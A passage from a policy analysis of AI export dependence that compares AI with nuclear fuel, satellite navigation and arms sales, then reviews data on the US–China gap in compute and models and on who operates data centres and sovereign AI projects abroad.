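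The political benefit to Moscow is less clear. Hungary, which has Soviet-built reactors and ordered two more from Rosatom, said after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine that it would veto European sanctions on the Russian nuclear industry. But Hungary also bought Russian oil and gas, and its government was friendlier to Moscow than most, so the reactors may not explain its position. Ukraine is a clearer case, because it repeatedly defied Russia while Russia was its main supplier of reactor fuel. Ukraine began testing fuel from the American company Westinghouse in 2005, had to withdraw damaged fuel assemblies in 2012, and stopped buying Russian fuel only after the invasion.

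### Satellite navigation

The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and let the rest of the world use it free. Until May 2000 the military deliberately degraded the signal for civilians, whose receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres, while American forces got a precise position. When President Clinton ended this practice, his government said it could still deny the signal to particular regions when national security required it.

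China and Europe worried about relying on the American GPS system and built their own. Chinese accounts trace BeiDou, the Chinese system, to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, when officers suspected that Washington had interfered with the GPS signal their missiles used. In 2001 the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europe would become a vassal of the United States without its own system. Kai-Fu Lee later used the same word about AI. American officials lobbied against Galileo, the European system, but failed to stop it.

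Building a navigation system independent of GPS was expensive. Europe's Galileo began service in December 2016, after about 17 years of work and more than €10 billion in spending. China completed BeiDou's global network in 2020 at a reported cost of around $10 billion. Russia already had a system, GLONASS, but let it decay in the 1990s until only a handful of satellites worked. Reviving it took about a third of the Russian space agency's budget in 2010, and it regained full global coverage in 2011.

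The buyers in this case paid all that to insure against something that had hardly ever happened. They did so because of the commitment problem: a promise not to switch off a signal is worth little while the United States can still do it. The US government seems to have recognised this, because in 2007 it announced that the next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal worldwide. By then Galileo was too far along to stop. The United States had already negotiated one concession, though. In 2004 the EU agreed to adjust Galileo's signals so that American forces could jam them in a war without jamming their own.

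GPS kept its users, however, because modern phones use several satellite navigation systems at once. The United States therefore kept most of the commercial benefit but lost most of its power to threaten other countries with being cut off from GPS.

### What arms sales have bought

Unlike these cases, arms sales are numerous enough for statistical analysis. They are also a fair comparison with AI services, since a modern air force needs spare parts, software and training for decades. The Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023) lists what makes an arms buyer dependent: a serious military threat, little domestic production, few suppliers, costly alternatives and reliance on others for maintenance. Dependence also varies a lot with the type of weapon. Rifles from different countries are much alike, but few countries make advanced fighters, and a new type may not work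 with the buyer's existing radars and missiles.

The standard study, Sislin's *Arms as Influence* (1994), covers 191 attempts by the United States between 1950 and 1992 to use arms transfers to make recipients comply with its wishes. Sislin coded each attempt as a success or a failure, then tested sixteen possible explanations for the results with a logit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes. According to the Cato Institute's *Risky Business*, which argues for far fewer arms sales, 80 of the attempts (42 percent) succeeded.

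Cato thinks even this rate is too high. In thirty of the successes, the United States traded arms for military bases (twenty cases), raw materials (five) or further purchases of American weapons (five). Without them the rate is (80 − 30) / (191 − 30), or 31 percent. That adjustment is somewhat harsh, because it removes the successful trades but keeps any that failed. But the objection is a good one, because a government that leases out a harbour in exchange for jets may not be acting out of dependence on them. Cato also points out that Sislin counted only immediate results, so a recipient that complied and later changed its mind still counts as a success.

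The conditions for success are probably more useful than the overall rate. Sislin found that attempts worked more often when the United States

- offered promises or rewards,
- wanted a change in foreign policy,
- was dealing with a civilian government,
- supplied a larger share of the recipient's arms, and
- acted in the first half of the Cold War, when it was generally more powerful.

Hirschman would have expected the finding about share. The finding about rewards fits less well with models in which a hegemon gets its way by threatening to exclude people.

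Any such list has a selection problem. Governments mostly try when they think they have a chance, which inflates the success rate, but the data also omit clients that give way before anyone asks. Winning concessions is also only one kind of influence. Krause (1991), in *Military statecraft power and influence in Soviet and American arms transfer relationships*, distinguishes bargaining power from structural power, roughly the ability to shape a client's circumstances, and hegemonic power, roughly the ability to shape its outlook. Sislin's data are of little use for measuring the last two.

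Later work on military aid is less encouraging for the supplier. A 2011 study by Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li compared American military aid between 1990 and 2004 with how much recipients cooperated. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's summary, *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*, governments that received aid cooperated less than those that got none. One exception was Georgia, which sent 2,000 soldiers to Iraq after a large increase in aid.

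The negative relationship between US aid and cooperation held, with limited exceptions, when the research allowed for the possibility that aid goes to difficult countries because they are difficult. Tessman and Sullivan, in *Bang for the Buck?*, describe models in which aid and cooperation each affect the other and models that correct for which countries get aid at all. The study's explanation is "reverse leverage": the United States gives most to countries whose bases, intelligence or oil it can't easily replace, and those countries know it. Washington also failed to use aid to reward cooperation or punish its absence. More cooperation tended to bring less aid in later years, and less cooperation often brought more. The explanation is still unsettled, since *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) starts from the same negative correlation and proposes a different one.

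Other research does find that dependence restrains buyers. In a 1998 study, David Kinsella concluded that new weapons make a state more inclined to fight, but that dependence on imported weapons makes it less so, because the supplier could stop deliveries during a war. Sadykova (2016) reviews his study in *Do Arms Have Influence?*. In her own tests, transfers of aircraft, especially transport aircraft, were associated with more cooperation, but transfers of land weapons were not.

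In February 2023 the UN General Assembly voted on a demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that nearly 90 percent of countries that import more arms from the United States than from Russia voted in favour, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those that import more from Russia. But the site warns that countries that buy Russian arms are often close to Russia in other ways.

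*Russia's invasion of Ukraine and votes in favor of Russia* (Farzanegan and Gholipour Fereidouni, 2023) finds that countries with Russian defence agreements were more likely to vote in Russia's favor, but so were major recipients of Russian aid and countries with a long history of left-wing government. *The Soviet Legacy and the Global South's Reactions to Russian Invasion* (2026) finds that developing countries which received more Soviet aid during the Cold War were less willing to condemn Russia three decades after the Soviet Union collapsed. The link is partly material, since Soviet-type weapons need Russian parts, and partly a matter of sentiment, which no supplier can withdraw and a new seller can't quickly gain.

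That influence, whatever its source, has not protected Russia's arms sales. Good Authority notes that Russia fell behind on deliveries to India because it put its own war first, and that India cancelled several contracts and put more effort into domestic production. Russia's share of world arms exports fell from 21 percent in 2016–20 to 6.8 percent in 2021–25, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Becomes World’s Largest Arms Importer as Russian Exports Collapse*.

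The Stimson Center also points to a contradiction in the American debate over arms sales. Officials argue that sales bring leverage, and also that if America doesn't sell, someone else will. If buyers can easily go elsewhere, the leverage is small. The same two claims appear together in arguments for exporting American AI. Both could be partly true, for example if switching suppliers is easy for new customers and hard for existing ones, but anyone who makes both claims should say which customers they mean.

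### Ding: spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

The cases so far concern power over buyers, while Jeffrey Ding's work concerns who gains from a new technology in the first place. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country rises by widely spreading a general-purpose technology, one that many sectors can use, such as electricity. The more common view is that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries. Ding argues that spreading a technology takes decades and depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors.

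He tests the two views on three periods:

- In the first industrial revolution, the usual story credits Britain's lead to cotton textiles. Ding credits the spread of iron machinery through many industries. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had far more mechanics who could install and adapt machines.
- In the second, before the First World War, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and much of chemistry. The United States nevertheless became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American firms adopted widely because the country trained mechanical engineers in large numbers.
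- In the late twentieth century, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. It didn't. The United States spread computers more widely through its economy and educated more people to program them.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz writes that Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first saw it as a way to provide spotter planes for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare.

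If Ding is right, an importing state with the engineers to put AI to use could gain more from it than the state that sells it. But wider use also gives the supplier more leverage, as in the worked example. Nineteenth-century Americans avoided this because they soon made their own machines. A country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on a foreign closed model still depends on its supplier.

These are only three cases, and other factors affected the outcome in each. The United States had a huge domestic market and abundant resources in 1900. Japan's property and stock market crash would have hurt its growth no matter how many programmers it had.

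A more fundamental reply is that AI may speed up research, including research on AI, whereas electric motors did not design better electric motors. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes the view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI breakthroughs could greatly accelerate scientific progress within a few years and so shift the balance of power. The first mover might then gain more than in Ding's cases. Suppose a follower is always six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If AI research accelerates until capability doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 64.

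This assumes that the follower stays six months behind. Distillation or published weights could shorten that delay, and the leader could lengthen it by keeping its best models to itself. Farms and law firms would also still have to reorganise their work to benefit from a more capable model, so Ding's argument may hold for national income even if it fails for cyberattack or weapons design, where a few users with the best system could be enough.

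### How far AI resembles these cases

No single earlier technology is a good match for AI, because AI's parts differ greatly in how much they cost to copy and in what the seller can withhold.

| Technology | Cost of copying | Continuing supply | Who controlled it | Time to escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery | Low | Not needed | Private makers, under a state ban | About 16 years after the ban |
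| Encryption | Very low | Not needed | Private firms, under licence | A few years |
| Nuclear fuel | Billions of dollars | Every year or two | States and large firms | One to two decades |
| Satellite navigation | About $10 billion | Constant | Governments | Roughly two decades |
| Fighter aircraft | Tens of billions of dollars | Parts and munitions | Private firms, under licence | Decades, if ever |
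| Closed AI model | High and rising | Every query | Private firms, under state orders | Not yet known |
| Open-weight AI model | Almost nothing | New versions and hardware | Anyone with a copy | None needed for the current version |

An open-weight model is about as hard to contain as encryption software was. Building a rival to the best closed models is more like building Galileo, except that the cost keeps rising. Europe could take 17 years over Galileo because GPS did much the same job throughout. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Over five years that would multiply it by between 32 and about 525, and a government that saved up to match today's frontier would end up with an outdated model.

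Chip owners have to go back to the supplier for replacements, much as reactor owners do for fuel. Hardware rules such as the short-lived AI Diffusion Framework of 2025 are therefore more like nuclear fuel policy than like the encryption controls. Countries that host foreign data centres also have some power. Winter-Levy reports the fear that a government could seize them, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Unlike the canal, though, a data centre needs a new generation of imported parts every couple of years.

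Private ownership could make AI exports both harder and easier to control. American software firms helped defeat encryption controls because they wanted foreign customers, and Winter-Levy notes that controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign competitors grow at American firms' expense. AI companies have the same reason to resist controls. But with encryption, the government was trying to stop the spread of copies that firms had already sold or that foreigners could write themselves, while a closed model leaves no such copies abroad.

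The biggest difference is that a cutoff from a closed AI model takes effect immediately. A reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings, and its owner can keep spare fuel on site. An air force that can't get new parts loses the use of its planes gradually. However, a model may be quicker to replace, because a substitute may already be online. Ukraine spent years proving that American fuel would work in its Soviet-designed reactors.

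## Measurements: who leads and for how long

American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and since 2023 they have built every model to reach the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of AI ability. Chinese companies have roughly a tenth as much computing power, but their models are usually only months behind. The first claim in the chain, that AI breakthroughs concentrate in a few states, is therefore correct, but the American lead over China is much smaller in models than in hardware.

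### Shares of compute and of models

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. Real performance can fall well short of the peak, for example if a chip lacks fast memory.

The research group Epoch AI has estimated national shares of AI compute in two ways. *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where chips ended up. It finds that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses company accounts, analysts' figures and data on large data centres to estimate who owns the chips. It finds that at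 the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 percent, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent.

The ownership count excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would raise China's share of ownership to roughly 8 percent. Part of the evidence is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Both counts also leave out computers that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that a US rule of November 2026 is meant to limit. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

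China looks stronger on data-centre capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. But a data centre can be full of ordinary web servers rather than AI chips, and earlier estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15.

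Counts of models also give China a larger share. For 2024, Segal reports 40 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 puts the numbers at 50 and 30, according to Caixin Global (2026). Such counts give the best model the same weight as one that barely qualifies. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, weights models by training compute and finds that the two countries account for nearly all of that compute.

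No third country has come close on these measures. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released a model that scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, 12 points below OpenAI's o3, released the month before. Britain's position depends partly on how models from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, are counted. Epoch credits DeepMind's Gemini models to both the United States and the United Kingdom in one table, and to the United States alone in another.

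### Horinger and Colossus 2

In November 2026 Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, explain how they estimated Horinger's capacity, mostly from satellite images:

1. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Four buildings had enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computers. Other buildings had too little cooling for AI servers, so Cottier and Bye left them out.
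2. They looked for signs that the four buildings were running, such as water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured smears where fans were turning. Three were running.
3. They used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside, and allowed four months between sale and installation. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
4. A 910C performs at about 0.76 of an H100, so the whole site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

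Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the American site at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger therefore has about 7 percent as much compute, or 13 percent at the top of its range.

Horinger has much less electricity than Colossus 2 and gets less computing power from each megawatt. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the working buildings have 170 megawatts for computers, 18 percent of Colossus 2's 946. Each megawatt supports about 480 H100-equivalents at Horinger and about 1,180 at Colossus 2. Horinger also cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $32,000 for Colossus 2.

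Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centre in the world had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. Horinger reached that size two years later, in August 2026. The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024, while Epoch expects Horinger to have only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

One site can't represent a whole country, but Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two others that probably match or slightly exceed it. Larger sites may follow. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned site with at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips.

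The Chinese founders whom Cheung and Wang cite also thought a shortage of compute put China about two years behind, but Chinese models are much closer than that.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Comparing models across several years is hard because a test that separated the models of 2023 is useless once newer models all score 95 percent. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argues that every benchmark suits only the models of its era and that a single fixed set of benchmarks gives a misleading picture of the gap.

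The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of tests together, a method that comes from the statistics of school exams. It assumes that a model with capability C will get this score on a benchmark with difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D, scores 50 percent. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce the known scores. No model has to take every test, just as chess ratings can compare two players who have never met but have had opponents in common.

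The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November Epoch reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

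One can convert a gap in points into months by finding when the leader first reached the follower's score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. In Epoch AI's data, the first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

That figure is rough, because the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The lag would be more than eight months at the bottom of that range, since GPT-5 had already passed that score in August 2025, and almost zero at the top. Some of the error probably affects all models alike, so the lag is less uncertain than these extremes suggest, but averages over many models are still more reliable than any single case.

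### The lead in months

Estimates of the lag depend on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) pairs each open-weight model with the first public closed model that scored as well on another combined index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an independent evaluator, on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models complete half the time. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 separate benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

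| Comparison | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American | ECI, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models behind closed | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
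| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open-weight) behind closed | Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (American, open-weight) behind closed | Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

The difference between results on public and private benchmarks is a reason to distrust the shorter lags. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and their models then score better on those questions than they would on new ones. This seems to raise followers' scores more than leaders'.

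The lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. This open-weight lag will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Moonshot had already released the model without its weights on 23 October, when the Chinese lag was 52 days.

China leads in open-weight models. By Raschka's measure, the best American one is about three months behind the best Chinese one. This is a problem for the United States if importing countries want models that nobody can take back.

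Mozilla also finds that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. I would not rely on this projection, because a follower that learns from the leader has less to learn as it gets closer.

Stanford's AI Index is the main dissent from the view that the United States still leads. According to the index, the performance gap with China "has effectively closed" and the two countries have swapped the lead several times since early 2025 (Business Today, 2026). In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 percent. Rogelberg (2026) reports that the index relies on scores from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena scores were around 1,500 at the time, so the lead was about 40 points, which means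 that people preferred the leading model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Many everyday questions are too easy to separate the best models, so Arena probably understates the gap on hard work such as research and programming.

Losing American models would set most foreign users back roughly two to ten months in AI capability, provided they could get Chinese or other open-weight models and had somewhere to run them.

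### A larger gap in cyber skills

The results on browser flaws that Woodward and Rogoyski report come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI, both government institutes, also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps from first access to full success and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at such tasks, reached step 11.

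Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two most capable closed models in earlier testing had completed it in six and seven. The network had no defenders and was built with a route to the goal, so a real company would be harder to attack.

By Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its weakness at cyberattack suggests a follower can nearly match the leader overall and still be far behind in a skill that governments care about. However, the institutes switched off the safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so someone who wanted help with hacking might have got more from the weaker model.

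The gap may also be temporary. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports an earlier analysis by the British institute, which found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap in cyber skills during 2026. In October, The Next Web reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent on a hacking test, up from 33 percent for its predecessor. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse, and without that step the model scored 90.5 percent.

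### What shortens a lead

Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold each year. At that rate, a country that can wait a year pays less than a tenth as much for the same ability. The price of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. These are the costs of using a model, so their fall helps buyers more directly than rival developers.

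Distillation lets a follower skip some of the leader's research. The follower sends many questions to the stronger model, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to imitate the rest. It gets examples of good work without first building a model that could produce them.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and isn't itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it in July talks as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers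 called it one factor among several.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at cyberattacks. This is plausible, because American models refuse many hacking requests, so a rival has fewer answers to copy. But it would not explain why the next version improved so much.

If distillation matters as much as the US government thinks, selling access to a closed model shortens the seller's lead. The company can't easily tell a customer who wants answers from one who wants training data. A ban on access would protect the lead, but it would also end the foreign sales that are supposed to bring influence.

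Published research and open weights help followers too. In January 2025, DeepSeek described how it trained its R1 reasoning model, and other laboratories soon reproduced parts of the method. Open weights reveal less about how to build the next model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data.

### What lengthens it

A shortage of chips is China's most obvious handicap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent in 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. In that case, Epoch AI estimates, Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and would get nine times as much compute out of each gigabyte, for a combined 99-fold advantage.

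Export policy could change this. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep export controls, argues that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

A chip shortage probably hurts a country more when it is trying to lead than when it is trying to follow. Discovering a better training method takes far more failed experiments than copying one that works. This may be why Chinese laboratories can be two years behind in data centre size but only months behind in their models.

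The leader could also pull away if AI speeds up AI research. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR saw internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

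When AI progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability. But rivals can also use AI in their research, including models that the leader sells or others publish. The acceleration therefore widens the gap only to the extent that the leader has better models, more chips to run them on, or both.

Laboratories also keep their strongest models to themselves for a time. The lags above start on the day a closed model became public, and Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. If an American laboratory uses a model for three months before releasing it, a Chinese competitor that seems three months behind is six months behind, unless it also has a better unreleased model. The private lag matters more for importing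 states' security, but they can buy only what is on sale, so the public lag is the relevant one for their choice of supplier.

### Whether the two states are in the same race

Some writers think the United States and China are competing for a single prize. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* argues that how long one country takes to match another's capabilities matters because "it changes who controls the future". Its example is superhuman AI programmers, which would give whichever country had them an enormous strategic advantage. If AI then helped to build better AI, a lead of a few months might decide which country wins.

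Others think that American laboratories are trying to build the most capable general system, while China's government mainly wants factories, hospitals and offices to use AI. China's "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council published in August 2025, gives this view some support. It aims for AI use of more than 70 percent in key areas by 2027. Rogelberg notes that China also leads in AI patents, publications and the installation of robots. If wide use is the real source of power, as Ding argues from earlier technologies, a few months' lead in models matters much less.

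The division is too simple, though. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company is aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The American government also wants wide adoption and promotes exports for that reason. China's emphasis on cheap and practical AI may be a response to its lack of chips rather than a preference, and nobody will know which until Chinese laboratories have enough compute to choose.

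The United States and China clearly compete for foreign users. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, speaking in Shanghai in July 2026, called for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation". He promised to work with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which observers see as a rival to American-led efforts. A country can win foreign users without having the best model if its models are cheap, good enough and easy to get.

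### What scores leave out

A benchmark measures how well one copy of a model performs, but national power also depends on how many copies a country can run. If American and Chinese models were equally good and equally efficient, the United States could still run about seven times as many copies on the chips within its borders. This difference also affects exports, because China can publish weights for the whole world at almost no cost but has far fewer chips for serving foreign customers directly.

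Test scores are also a poor guide to commercial strength and security of supply. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. It also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

General benchmarks also don't show whether an army can use a model in a war, or whether a ministry has staff who can fit it into their work. An importing state that relies on them may even choose the wrong supplier. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds its own speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A slightly higher ECI score would be of little use to that broadcaster.

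## Trade and usage data: who gets AI from whom

Most countries get AI from several foreign suppliers, and the leading supplier differs by layer. American companies design most of the world's AI chips and run about half of the data centres outside the United States, measured by recorded investment. On the one large marketplace that publishes its traffic, Chinese developers make most of the open-weight models that programmers use. The second claim in the chain, that other states import the results of AI breakthroughs, is therefore well supported. The data are much less useful for estimating how much losing a supplier would harm an importing state.

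### Chips

Customs statistics don't reliably show who buys AI hardware from whom, because they track goods rather than the companies behind them. An Nvidia chip designed in California may be made in Taiwan and built into a server in Mexico. A country that buys the server records an import from Mexico, even though the US government can block the sale.

Akimitsu reports that Nvidia supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation in training and running models. Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Almost every country imports these chips, including the United States, which designs them but has most of them made abroad.

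### Who runs the data centres

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries, excluding the United States. The researchers used the search engine Perplexity to look for projects in 193 countries, then read the news reports and government announcements themselves. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the facility or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only lent money or supplied hardware. They treated a list of well-known firms, such as Microsoft, Huawei and Orange, as operators by default, and checked each case by hand.

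| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 1% or less | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American firms run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but theirs are the expensive ones and account for nearly half of the total investment value. Richardson and colleagues use investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity, which few projects disclose. Among projects with a known operator, the American share of the value is about 75 percent.

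They also write that foreign companies operate roughly 53 percent of the value, which is the sum of the American and Chinese shares. This is slightly too high because most of the Chinese 5 percent is in China, where Chinese firms aren't foreign, and only 1 percent is elsewhere. The foreign share in their data is closer to half.

The operator's nationality matters because a government can claim legal authority over its own companies abroad as well as over its own territory. A data centre in Chile run by an American company is subject to Chilean law, but the company is also subject to American law. Both the United States and China have laws that require their companies to answer government requests for data wherever they store it.

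To estimate how far American authority could reach, Richardson and colleagues start with an outside estimate that 54 percent of the world's capacity is in the United States. They add 48 percent of the other 46 percent, which gives 76 percent. This rough figure would be too high if the sample misses many Chinese data centres, which is likely, because China publishes little about them. It would be too low if American firms run many of the projects with no known operator. If they ran all of those, the total would be about 93 percent.

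Legal authority also doesn't guarantee control. The host country may forbid what Washington demands, and the outcome then depends on the company and on any agreement between the two governments. Control is probably weaker still for some firms on the default list, such as Equinix, which mostly rents space in its buildings to customers who bring their own machines.

The review also found little overlap between the countries where American and Chinese firms invest. It recorded operator investment by only American firms in 26 countries and by only Chinese firms in 8, mostly in Africa and South Asia. Only five countries (Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia) had both. A country with operators from only one side has less chance to use competition between the two to bargain, although the sample may have missed an operator from the other side.

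The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements and much of the recent construction boom. They also include planned projects, some of which may never open. About 12 percent of the projects already had reports of a serious setback, such as a delay or cancellation.

### What counts as a sovereign project

CNAS has tracked government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China since December 2022. To be included in its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a project must have a documented government commitment, an explicit national purpose and real public money. Where the budget is disclosed, the minimum is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models or data. CNAS excludes contracts that mainly buy ready-made AI services, so the index would not count a government giving all its officials accounts with a foreign chatbot, which is one of the simplest ways for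 a state to import AI.

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the August update to the index, reports that 37 percent of projects disclosed no foreign partner, up from 31 percent in April 2026. The share with a known foreign partner is therefore 63 percent; the often-quoted figure of about 70 percent was correct in April. CNAS also found that four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner involve at least one American company, possibly alongside other partners, so about half of all projects have a known American partner. This finding is often misquoted as four-fifths of the foreign partners being American.

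CNAS also counts as a partner any company whose technology a project critically needs, even if the two have no formal agreement, so a government that buys Nvidia chips through a dealer has Nvidia as a partner. But some entries leave out suppliers that meet this definition. For A.X K1, a South Korean model, CNAS lists only Korean partners, although the developers trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, according to the same entry.

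The index and the data-centre review can also classify the same facility in opposite ways. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion Sovereign AI Cloud is one of the larger entries in the index. But it uses Nvidia chips and Oracle operates its cloud, so under Richardson and colleagues' rules it would be an American-operated data centre.

By August the index covered 184 projects in 67 countries. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) adds that all ten countries that joined in the first half of 2026 have low or middle incomes. But the ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These totals include money that governments have announced but not spent.

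### National models built on Qwen

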